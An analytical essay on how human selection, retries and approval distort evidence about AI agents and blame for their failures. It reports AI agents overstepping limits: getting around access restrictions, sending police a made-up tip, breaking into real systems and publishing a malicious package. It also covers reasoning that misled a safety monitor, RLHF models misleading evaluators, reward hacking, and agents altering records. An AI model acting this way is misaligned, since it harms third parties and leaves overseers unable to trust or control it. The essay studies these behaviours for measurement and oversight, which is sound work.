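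*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) defines an agentic system through the interaction of humans, agents and their environment. Import AI's *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026) recounts that Eric Drexler expected powerful AI to arrive as many interacting services instead of one independent agent. Barandiaran and Almendros argue that a person and a language model can form what they call "midtended" agency, in which the AI helps to produce the person's intentions as well as carry them out. The data-analysis conversations may be an example, since the model supplied many of the requirements.

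Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, would allow either boundary, because they argue that whether something is an agent always depends on prior choices, including where to draw the line around it. They borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a stick, which can count as part of the person using it or as part of the surroundings. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this would make agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system.

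That objection matters less for practical questions, because some facts don't depend on where the agent's boundary is drawn. If the user leaves, the relaunching stops, whether or not the user counts as part of the agent. Treating the user and the AI as one agent may be accurate while they work together, but its main weakness is that it doesn't show what the AI would do without the user.

The remaining view is that the AI component pursues goals within each run, whatever happens between runs. Another of Flint's examples supports this view. A simple program computes the square root of two by repeatedly improving an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate halfway through, the program still reaches the right answer. A person chose the target and started the program, but did not help it recover. Claude likewise kept looking for Knuth's construction after many of its own approaches had failed.

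The disagreement with Barandiaran and Almendros is partly about whether an assigned goal can count as the agent's own. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* uses a looser notion, functional agency, which requires a system to choose actions toward an objective and represent how actions lead to outcomes, but not to have invented the objective. This notion is more useful for predicting behavior because an agent may take the same shortcuts whether it chose its objective or was given it.

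Some behavior doesn't seem to come from the user's goal. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* argues that models tend to act as though they have their own goals, which it calls implicit agency. It cites a report by Alibaba researchers that one of the company's agents had connected to an external address and effectively opened a backdoor in its firewall. If nobody asked the agent to do that, it is hard to attribute it to a persistent user.

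Flint suggests asking whether a tiny change could give a system a new target while leaving it just as effective. This test helps locate the goal. If someone secretly alters the instructions for one of the twenty runs, the user will probably notice the wrong result and restore them. If the user changes her mind, every later run will change, so the goal of the whole series depends mainly on her. Within a run, though, her change of mind has no effect until she intervenes, while an altered instruction can redirect everything the agent does next. The user can therefore be the source of persistence over a week even if the AI component is the source over an hour.

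### An agent left to run for days

Suppose a user gives an agent a task on Monday and doesn't check on it until Friday. The scaffold restarts the agent after errors and passes its notes to a fresh copy whenever the context window fills up.

The user no longer supplies the persistence, because she isn't relaunching anything. She did choose the goal, which is still a reason to credit her. Treating her and the AI as one agent explains very little here, since Wednesday's work would be the same if she disappeared on Tuesday. The whole week is a single run, so the view that the AI component pursues goals within a run fits best. But by Thursday the agent may be working from its own summary of earlier summaries. If those summaries have drifted from the original task, the user's instruction no longer fully explains what the agent is trying to do.

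AI companies are moving toward this kind of work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. By Anthropic's count, Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. In one project, agents designed every experiment and people only set the direction.

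Pistillo and colleagues also estimate that people review less than 0.01% of the activity of agents inside such companies. At Anthropic, automatic monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and people read about 50 of them, or roughly one in a million of all transcripts. These figures don't measure how much human selection remains, because the reviewers are looking for harmful behavior, and the engineers who started the agents may still read, correct or discard the results.

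According to the report, Claude sessions at Anthropic also spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, which suggests that people are still closely involved. Some of that time may come from finished sessions that nobody has closed, but an agent that stops until someone answers is not persisting on its own. Much of today's work probably falls between the twenty relaunches and the unattended week. To judge whether the agent or the person is persisting, observers need to know how long the agent worked between human choices.

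### Who is responsible

Selecting among an AI's outputs can give the AI too much credit and too little blame. If a user discards four failed attempts and keeps the fifth, the agent looks reliable to her colleagues. When something later goes wrong, they may assume she used it badly.

Approval has a similar effect. The reviewer in the 50-step task reduces the failure rate from 92% to 41%, but an investigator who studies only the remaining failures will find that she approved a wrong step in every one. Nobody investigates the errors she caught, because they caused no incident.

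*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can take the blame for the failures of an automated system they had little control over. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because a person who takes the blame in this way protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, so the automation handed control to the pilots amid a series of alarms. They raised the nose when they should have lowered it. The angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and stopped the stall warning. The warning came back whenever a pilot began to correct the mistake. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but American headlines focused on the pilots.

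Elish found the same tendency in the response to a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian. The software had failed to recognize the pedestrian correctly, and the car's built-in safety features were off in autonomous mode. Early coverage soon focused on the safety driver, who had been looking down. The local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver.

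People who approve an agent's actions can end up in the same position. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, 86% of the testers let a clearly dangerous command through. If one of them had done so on a real project, the log would have recorded a human approval. When most people make the same mistake, it is stronger evidence about the approval process than about the person who clicked. Similarly, US aviation rules make the pilot directly responsible for the aircraft, while an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over.

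Qi, Schölkopf and Jin propose a rule that could make this problem worse. Under their rule, a person is responsible if the AI asks her to decide and she would have made the same mistake without it. If the AI doesn't ask, the AI and whoever designed the mechanism for asking are responsible. This gives developers a reason to include such a mechanism, but also a reason to have the AI ask about everything. Too many requests would tire the reviewer and make her responsible for the result.

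Operators don't always take the blame. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from the 1980s, gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the manufacturer was blamed. Elish notes that the operators had no way to see the malfunction, and that the public learned of the accidents only after months of investigation. She expects moral crumple zones to form mostly right after a highly publicized accident, when people know little about its causes.

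A dispute at Amazon shows how quickly these questions get mixed up. In December 2025, a system at its cloud division failed for 13 hours. According to GeekWire's summary, sources told the Financial Times that engineers had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes without intervening, and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and not AI. It also said the outage affected one cost-tracking service in one region.

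Both accounts of the cause could be true, since the outage may have required both an agent that chose to delete the environment and a setting that allowed it to. The engineers presumably wanted to fix a problem, so the deletion served their goal badly. People controlled the access settings, so this is a less clear case of a moral crumple zone than the cockpit of Flight 447. But Amazon sells Kiro, which gave it a commercial reason to blame the user. Amazon later required peer review for access to live systems, which adds human selection where there had apparently been too little.

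Fortune (2026) reports that after a later series of incidents, an internal document prepared for a meeting listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but that reference disappeared before the meeting. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI hadn't caused it.

Companies can also benefit if the blame falls on the AI. Timaite and Castelle argue in *Agents without Agency* that agency is something people attribute to one another in social situations, and that a model can't simply possess it. They warn that calling models agents may help companies and developers shift accountability onto opaque software. Blaming the nearest user and blaming the model can both distract from the people who designed the system.

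More detailed records would help, but they wouldn't be enough. In *When No One Owns the Judgment*, Ye (2026) argues that tracing who contributed what can't determine who should answer for it. A peer reviewer may submit an AI's criticism without being able to defend it, while a journalist who has checked every fact may lose credit by admitting to using AI. That gives the journalist a reason to hide the AI's part, so undisclosed AI help can make a person look better, just as undisclosed human help can make an AI look better.

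Ye recommends identifying the decisions that a person must be able to explain, endorse and correct. For coding agents, these could be the plan and the decision to merge the finished work, rather than every command. Claude Code users seem to exercise more judgment over plans, since they reject plans far more often than permission prompts. It would be fairer to hold people responsible for decisions they had the time and information to make.

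### Human work is edited too

One objection is that counting a user's retries against an agent holds AI to an unfair standard. Writers discard drafts, scientists repeat failed experiments, and editors and referees improve the results. Few people would deny a novelist credit for a book because an editor asked for three rewrites.

Human selection matters when someone compares results that people have selected to different degrees, but not when the question is only whether the finished work is good. Suppose an agent solves a task 20% of the time and a programmer solves it 50% of the time. If a user keeps the best of five independent attempts by the agent, its success rate rises to 67%, so it seems to beat the programmer. With five independent attempts of her own, the programmer would reach 97%, so she does better than the agent when both get the same number of attempts.

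The inequality can also work against the AI. In the later First Proof batches, each system had 24 hours and one submission per problem, while the mathematicians had as long as they needed to find and revise their own proofs, so comparing the two sets of proofs would underrate the AI. When Feng and colleagues compared versions of Gemini Deep Think at different levels of computing power, they ran the model exactly once for each problem at each level to rule out cherry-picking.

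If a company can buy five agent runs and a careful review for less than one attempt by a programmer, it may reasonably compare them at equal cost instead of equal numbers of attempts, provided that it counts the reviewer's time. But that comparison measures what the agent and reviewer can do together. If the company plans to dismiss the reviewer, it needs to know the agent's success rate without her.

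## What deployed agents can show about classical alignment predictions

Anyone testing the classical alignment predictions needs to know how an agent behaves without human review, as does a company that wants to remove its reviewer. Most evidence about deployed agents comes from runs that somebody kept, which can make a behavior look rarer or more common than it is.

### How discarding hides a behavior

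Suppose that a share r of an agent's runs show some unwelcome behavior, such as taking more access than the task needs. Users notice and discard a share c of those runs and try again, and they keep all the others. Of all runs, r(1 − c) show the behavior and survive, while 1 − r don't show it and survive. Together these make up 1 − rc of all runs, so the rate of the behavior among kept runs is

r(1 − c) / (1 − rc).

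With r = 2% and c = 90%, this comes to 0.2%. The behavior appears in one run in 50, but in only about one kept run in 500.

An observer usually knows the rate among kept runs, k, and wants to know r. Solving for r gives k / (1 − c(1 − k)). The table shows what r would be if 0.2% of kept runs showed the behavior.

| Share of bad runs that users discard | True rate of the behavior |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.2% |
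| 50% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 2.0% |
| 99% | 16.7% |

Without knowing c, the observer can't tell whether the behavior is very rare or fairly common. The problem is worst for behavior that users dislike and easily spot, because c is close to 1 for such behavior.

Users also discard runs for other reasons, mostly because the task failed. If they discard a share d of the runs that don't show the behavior, selection multiplies the odds of the behavior by (1 − c)/(1 − d), which exceeds 1 when d is greater than c. Suppose an agent that meets a blocked download gets around the block and finishes the task in 2% of runs, and stops and reports the problem in the rest. If users keep every finished run and discard 75% of the others, 7.5% of kept runs will contain the workaround. Selection therefore makes behavior that users object to rarer among kept runs, and behavior that gets results more common. It can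 do either to a workaround, depending on whether the user notices it.

### Records that keep the unwanted runs

Complete logs avoid this filter. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a review from October, describes four kinds of behavior. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used URL shorteners to evade limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

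On July 18, in an automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a page about an unsolved homicide, it used a Philadelphia police form to submit a tip about having seen someone "matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description. The tip's notification email went to spam. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), neither the police nor Anthropic knew about the tip until Anthropic found it in its own test logs on September 28. A collection of user reports would have missed this case because the test had no user.

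People contributed to the false tip through the instructions they gave Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that these instructions prohibited logins, new accounts, purchases, personal data and destructive submissions, but allowed Claude to submit other forms. Claude still invented the testimony itself. This has little to do with the classical predictions, though, because inventing a witness did not help Claude get past any obstacle or gain anything.

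Most of the other cases are more relevant. A Korean-language summary of the review, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), explains that they involved what Anthropic calls persistence, in which an agent that can't finish the task as instructed works around a restriction instead of stopping. These cases support a modest version of the classical view, in which an agent treats a limit as an obstacle to its goal. The cases from evaluations are better evidence for this than those from internal use, where an employee may have been pressing for a result.

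The cases don't show how often this happens, since a list of incidents omits the runs in which Claude stopped at the restriction. Nor do they show how much of the behavior was defiance and how much was a poor guess about what the task allowed. Anthropic thinks some of the failures might have been avoided if the tasks had clearly stated the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries, but says this is hardly an excuse because people give agents ambiguous tasks every day.

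The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent has to break into a simulated network and retrieve protected data. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude went beyond the intended scope in nine of the 43 runs (21%), affecting real people and organizations. With so few runs, the true rate in this setting could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and Anthropic's safeguards for generally released models were off.

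Rates like this depend heavily on the situation. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four other incidents, in which Claude models had broken into real systems during capture-the-flag exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. An initial search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the incidents, so Anthropic widened the search to 481 million. Software flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found no further incidents of similar severity.

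The four incidents took place in seven runs out of 481 million transcripts, very few of which can have offered a comparable opportunity. When Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. For the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the figure was about 30%. These rates are tens of millions of times higher than seven in 481 million, so a propensity means little without a description of the situation.

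### Seeking resources

Users refuse requests for broad access and stop agents that run up large bills, so the runs they keep should contain less resource seeking than agents attempt. But users can also be the source of resource seeking. Someone who tells an agent to use whatever it needs, and reruns the task until it is done, will tend to keep the runs in which the agent took more resources.

One of the September incidents shows resource seeking with no user involved. Mythos 5 had decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, a public site that supplies most of the Python software people install. It needed an account there, which required an email address, which required a phone number. To pay for a number, it tried to use credentials for online payment processors and to find cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. It published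 the package, 15 systems installed it, and Claude used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

The exercise didn't call for money, but Claude looked for some to buy a phone number, which was itself only a means to completing the task. Omohundro and Bostrom described this kind of reasoning. Their argument also predicts that a capable agent will gather more than it currently needs, since extra resources are likely to be useful later. Claude, however, wanted only enough for one number and moved on when it found a free alternative, and Anthropic found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task in any of the incidents. So there is good evidence that agents will seek resources for the next step, but these incidents don't show open-ended accumulation. The task also matters, because people had asked for a cyberattack, and attackers are supposed to acquire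 access that nobody gave them.

Games offer evidence from a milder setting. *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents* (Pan, 2026), a doctoral dissertation, describes MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark built from text-based adventure stories. Agents trained to maximize points were less averse to gaining power than an agent that chose its actions at random. No user selected the ruthless runs, but people wrote the stories and decided what would earn points. In one game, killing a particular character is an official achievement. Adventure stories probably reward ruthlessness more often than office work does. Simple measures, such as prompting the agent to behave ethically, reduced the harm.

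### Resisting correction

Unassisted runs are the best evidence about an agent's skill, but they provide little evidence about the prediction that agents will resist correction, because nobody is there to correct them.

Ordinary use gives agents many occasions to ignore objections, but users then remove many of the results. If an agent ignores an objection, its user may stop it and start again, discarding the run and the evidence in it. An agent's stubbornness can also come from its operator, as when MJ Rathbun's operator instructed the agent not to stand down.

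Bostrom's argument about resistance concerns an agent that acts to stop people from changing its goal. Developers in the study by Tang and colleagues complained most often about agents that broke explicit instructions, but an agent can do that because it lost track of the instruction. Getting around a paywall is not resistance in Bostrom's sense, since the paywall is not an attempt to correct the agent.

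Anthropic studied how three of the models in the September incidents responded to new information. Researchers restarted the recorded runs from chosen points, sometimes after editing the evidence in front of the model, and observed what it did next:

- Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, it went ahead much less often.
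- Mythos 5 continued its attack when they made it clearer that the environment was real, and stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- An internal research model had stopped of its own accord once it realized that its target was real. In most of the restarted runs it continued, so the original outcome may have been lucky.

This is recklessness, and in Mythos 5 it was severe. But enough information about the real situation could still change what the models did, and Anthropic found no attempts to evade oversight. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task. These findings are some evidence against a strong tendency to resist correction, but they are not conclusive because nobody tried to shut the models down or change their goals during the incidents.

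### Holding on to a goal

The classical arguments assume an agent that pursues a goal for long enough that preparing for the future is useful. People can keep an agent on a goal for longer than it would manage alone. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of drifting away from its task in any given hour. Half of its runs will have drifted after about 13.5 hours. If a user notices and reverses four out of five drifts, the effective rate falls to 1% an hour, and half of the runs will have drifted after about 69 hours. An onlooker who didn't know about the corrections would think the agent could hold a goal about five times as long as it can by itself.

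The runs in the September incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work with no human messages, so an AI component can stick to one task for more than a day by itself. This doesn't establish that such long runs are typical. We know about these runs because they did damage, and an agent that lost track of its task after two hours would probably never have reached a real target.

### Goodhart's law and human approval

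Human selection of agents' outputs biases the evidence on most of the predictions. For Goodhart's law, however, that selection is part of what needs testing, because a person's approval is itself a flawed measure of good work. The law can therefore properly be tested on people and AI as a combined system.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) is the most direct experiment. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on a reward meant to capture what people approve of. The study used it to train models on question answering and programming, then had people evaluate the outputs. The models had learned to persuade the evaluators even when the outputs were wrong.

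To check whether training would have this effect under any reward, the study included a control that rewarded the model only for correct answers, or for programs that passed every test. The model's work became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or fell, and the rate at which evaluators accepted wrong work rose much less than under the imperfect reward. When answering questions, the model had no incentive to explain itself well, so its explanations were unconvincing and evaluators often chose "unsure". The comparison indicates that the flawed reward caused the extra persuasiveness.

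The models in that experiment are old, but newer ones can also persuade a reviewer with a bad argument. Anthropic tested whether monitors that read a model's reasoning would have caught the September incidents. They would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that the environment was simulated and no real harm was occurring. The monitor was software, so this result is not evidence about human reviewers, but it shows that handing review to an AI does not remove the problem.

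Optimization against a flawed measure can also arise without training or filtering. Pan calls this *in-context reward hacking*. It occurs when an agent's output affects the world, the result returns to the agent as feedback, and the agent adjusts. In one experiment, GPT-4 wrote Twitter posts and revised them over several rounds to attract more engagement. The posts became more engaging but also more toxic, even when the prompt included an explicit instruction to avoid toxic content. The effect was stronger in larger Claude 3 models.

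In another experiment, closer to the persistence cases, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 worked in a simulated environment with software tools and used error messages to recover from failures. The more errors they tried to get around, the more unsafe actions they took. This suggests that persistence and recklessness can have the same source, since an agent that never tried to get around errors would be safer but much less useful.

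A user who pastes in the latest figures and asks for a better version builds such a loop by hand. This can have a larger effect than choosing among attempts, because each round of feedback changes what the agent produces next. The optimization then depends partly on the user, even though she never asked for toxic posts and may not want them.

Tests that stop after one answer will miss all of this. Pan recommends evaluating agents over more rounds of feedback, including more kinds of feedback loops, and injecting unusual events.

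### Deceiving overseers

Reviewers keep what looks good, so selection can favor misleading work even if the agent has no intention to mislead. Suppose that out of 1,000 runs, 200 are right, 760 are wrong but described accurately, and 40 are wrong but falsely reported as successes. A reviewer keeps 90% of the right runs (180), 10% of the accurately described failures (76), and 60% of the falsely reported ones (24). Her selection raises the share of failures that are falsely reported from 5% to 24%.

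This makes misreporting in kept work poor evidence of a deceptive agent, since the false claims might be honest mistakes that got past the reviewer. But if a developer then trains on the kept runs, the model may learn to make false claims more often, and the misreporting would no longer come from selection alone.

The deception that worried Bostrom is harder to detect. An agent that cooperates only while people can correct it would behave just like a trustworthy one during that time. A year of good behavior under supervision would be about equally likely from either kind of agent, so it barely helps to tell them apart. Better record-keeping would not solve this, because the discarded runs would not contain the misbehavior either.

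Researchers can instead vary what the agent believes about who is watching. Anthropic did something like this when it questioned Mythos 5 about its actions. The model admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers. This fits the dependence on an audience that the prediction describes, but the answers were also inconsistent in other ways, and the model had not tried to conceal evidence of its actions during the incidents. Analysis of its internal activity gave only weak evidence that some of its statements didn't match its internal state.

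Anthropic has also published case studies in which agents altered records, hid a code change, mislabeled a transcript or coached a person standing in for the user. Researchers searched simulated deployments for bad behavior so that developers would have concrete failures to measure. They were therefore selecting for bad runs, which ordinary users discard. The cases show that current agents can behave in these ways, but not how often they do.

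### Separating the agent from the people

The most direct way to separate the agent's contribution from the person's is to give the agent the same tasks with and without a person. First Proof's later batches ran the condition without people. The difference in results measures everything the person contributes, but it combines the effects of their choices and their ideas. Adding a condition in which the person can reject finished attempts but can't write anything would separate these effects. If the agent succeeds 20% of the time alone, 45% with bare rejection and 60% with full help, then selection added 25 percentage points and writing added another 15.

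Such comparisons need nearly 400 tasks in each condition to reliably tell a 50% success rate from a 60% one, far more than the ten in a First Proof batch. They also work badly when users discover what they want as they work.

Logs that keep discarded runs reveal both r and c. They also make rare behavior easier to find. At a true rate of 2%, about 150 complete runs give a 95% chance of seeing the behavior at least once. If users' filtering lowers the rate to 0.2% among kept runs, the same chance requires about 1,500 of them. Even logs that keep every run miss behavior that would have appeared after users stopped a run early. For example, an agent that would have asked for administrator rights at step 40 won't do so if its user stops it at step 10. Logs also omit work that nobody recorded, as SWE-chat's missing sessions show.

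Random acceptance can serve as a control for human judgment. If a person keeps 30% of an agent's runs and a computer separately keeps a random 30%, any systematic difference between the two sets must come from the person's judgment, because random selection changes the mix of behaviors only by chance. This control works less well for approving single actions, because even a random refusal changes what the agent proposes next. Random approval is also unsafe outside a sandbox, since it lets dangerous actions through.

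Swapping models while keeping the same person shows how much the model contributes to their joint performance. The result can be misleading, because a good reviewer hides differences between models. The earlier 50-step task can illustrate this by pairing the reviewer who catches 80% of wrong steps first with the original agent, then with a better one that gets 99% of steps right.

| | No reviewer | With the reviewer |
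|---|---|---|
| Agent with 95% of steps right | 8% | 59% |
| Agent with 99% of steps right | 61% | 90% |

The better model adds 53 points when it works alone but only 31 when the reviewer can catch mistakes. A company that tested both models with its best engineers would underestimate the difference between them. People also adapt to the model they are using, so the same person may check less carefully once she trusts it. Hiding the models' names and varying their order would reduce this problem but not remove it.

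Counting every started task accounts for tasks that users quietly abandon. Suppose that users start 1,000 tasks, abandon 300 and succeed at 630 of the other 700. The success rate among completed tasks is 90%. Among all started tasks, it lies between 63%, if every abandoned task would have failed, and 93%, if every one would have succeeded. Asking a sample of users why they gave up would narrow this range. This method requires the software to record each task when it starts, and it still misses tasks that people never tried because they expected the agent to fail.

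Fixing the number of attempts beforehand also prevents a subtler error, in which stopping at the first success inflates the estimated success rate. If many users each retry a task until it succeeds and report one divided by their number of attempts, the average report is p·ln(1/p)/(1 − p), where p is the agent's true success rate. For an agent that succeeds 20% of the time, this average is about 40%, twice the true rate. Every user reports honestly, but the average gives too much weight to runs that succeed early. Averaging the users' success rates over a fixed number of attempts would avoid this error, as would dividing total successes by total attempts across all users. Fixing the number doesn't help if a user has already tuned the instruction on earlier attempts that she doesn't count.

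Researchers can measure the effect of a single human message by restarting a run from a chosen point, as Anthropic did with the September incidents. They would delete the user's correction from a recorded session, let the agent continue many times, and compare the outcomes with continuations that include the correction. This could show, for example, whether Claude would have found a constraint solver for Knuth's even case without Stappers' tip. The method needs a full log and an environment that can return to its earlier state, which rules out most work on live websites. It also measures only the message's effect at that point, which the agent may have reached through many earlier corrections.

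### Simulated users

Most of these designs are expensive because they need people to do the same work repeatedly. Simulated users could replace them. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) builds a simulated user from the record of a real coding session. Language models extract what the user wanted, what she required before she was satisfied, and what prompted each request. After each turn by a new agent, the simulator checks the work against these criteria and writes a reply in the user's style. Resending the user's old messages wouldn't work, because a complaint about saving changes too early wouldn't apply to an agent that hasn't done so.

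To test whether the SWE-WhatIf simulator responds to what an agent does, Kim and colleagues replayed 89 sessions with two versions of an agent. One was told to repeat the actions that the real user had objected to, and the other was told to avoid them. A faithful simulator should give better scores to the agent that avoids them. That agent won 66.3% of the comparisons with SWE-WhatIf, counting a tie as half a win. With three earlier simulators, it won between 51% and 56%, which could easily have been chance.

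So the simulator reacts to the agent's behavior, though far from perfectly. In 52% of replays it added requests that the real user had never made, and in 21% it left out a request that still applied. Sixteen programmers read replays of their own sessions and judged that 49% of the simulated replies sounded like them, 38% partly did, and 13% did not.

The score combines the agent's work with the user's effort. It multiplies the share of goals met by (messages from the real user + 1)/(messages from the simulated user + 1). If an agent meets 80% of the goals, and the simulated user needed seven messages where the real one needed five, the score is 80 × 6/8 = 60. A combined score is reasonable for choosing a product, but reporting the two parts separately is better for distinguishing the agent's contribution from the user's. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 met almost the same share of goals, 65.3%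 and 65.1%, yet scored 81.6 and 78.0, apparently because Opus needed slightly fewer messages.

Rankings also depended on the user. GPT-6 Sol ranked first of five models on tasks where no request depended on something that happened during the work, and fourth on tasks where some did. A model's contribution to a composite system therefore varies with the user, so testing it with a single user, however well chosen, isn't enough to measure it.

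The simulator's main weakness for testing the classical predictions is that the simulated user reacts only to things the recording provides evidence about. If a new agent gives itself an administrator account, and the real user never faced anything like that, the simulated user will ignore it. This doesn't matter to a researcher counting what agents attempt, and may even help, since nobody filters the attempts. But it makes the simulator a poor guide to what real users would allow.

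The simulator also reads every action the agent takes, while real users skim, so it makes people look more careful than they are. It counts anything the user didn't object to as something she was happy with, including actions she never noticed. A study of oversight would have to add fatigue deliberately, for example by making the simulated user miss more as the session goes on.

### Interaction cards

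Researchers can't run experiments on every published result, so readers also need to know how each one was produced. Feng, Trinh and colleagues proposed human-AI interaction cards in their paper on Aletheia's mathematical research. These short records accompany a result and show the main exchanges between the people and the AI. A card for Knuth's problem would include his statement of it, Stappers' reminders and restarts, and the tip about the solver.

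Current reporting is incomplete. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems that carry out scientific research. Code was available for 83% of them, but the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run were available for only 38%. They also recorded whether each paper disclosed how its results had been selected. Their two coders agreed less often on this than on what had been released, which suggests that many papers describe selection too vaguely for readers to be sure. They propose a checklist for reviewers that links each disclosure to the failure it would expose.

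A card can show what kind of help people gave, in particular whether they only chose among attempts or also supplied ideas. It can't show how much the help mattered, because it includes no run without help. It also depends on the honesty and memory of the people who write it, who may not think of a restart or a discarded draft as help. A card would be much more informative if it also listed the number of tasks started, the number of attempts at each, and the rule for stopping, particularly if software filled in the two counts.

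Even a complete card covers only a published result. If a hundred people give an agent an open problem and one succeeds, there will be one card, and it may correctly list a single attempt with no human help. Counting the other ninety-nine people would require a register that people sign before they start.
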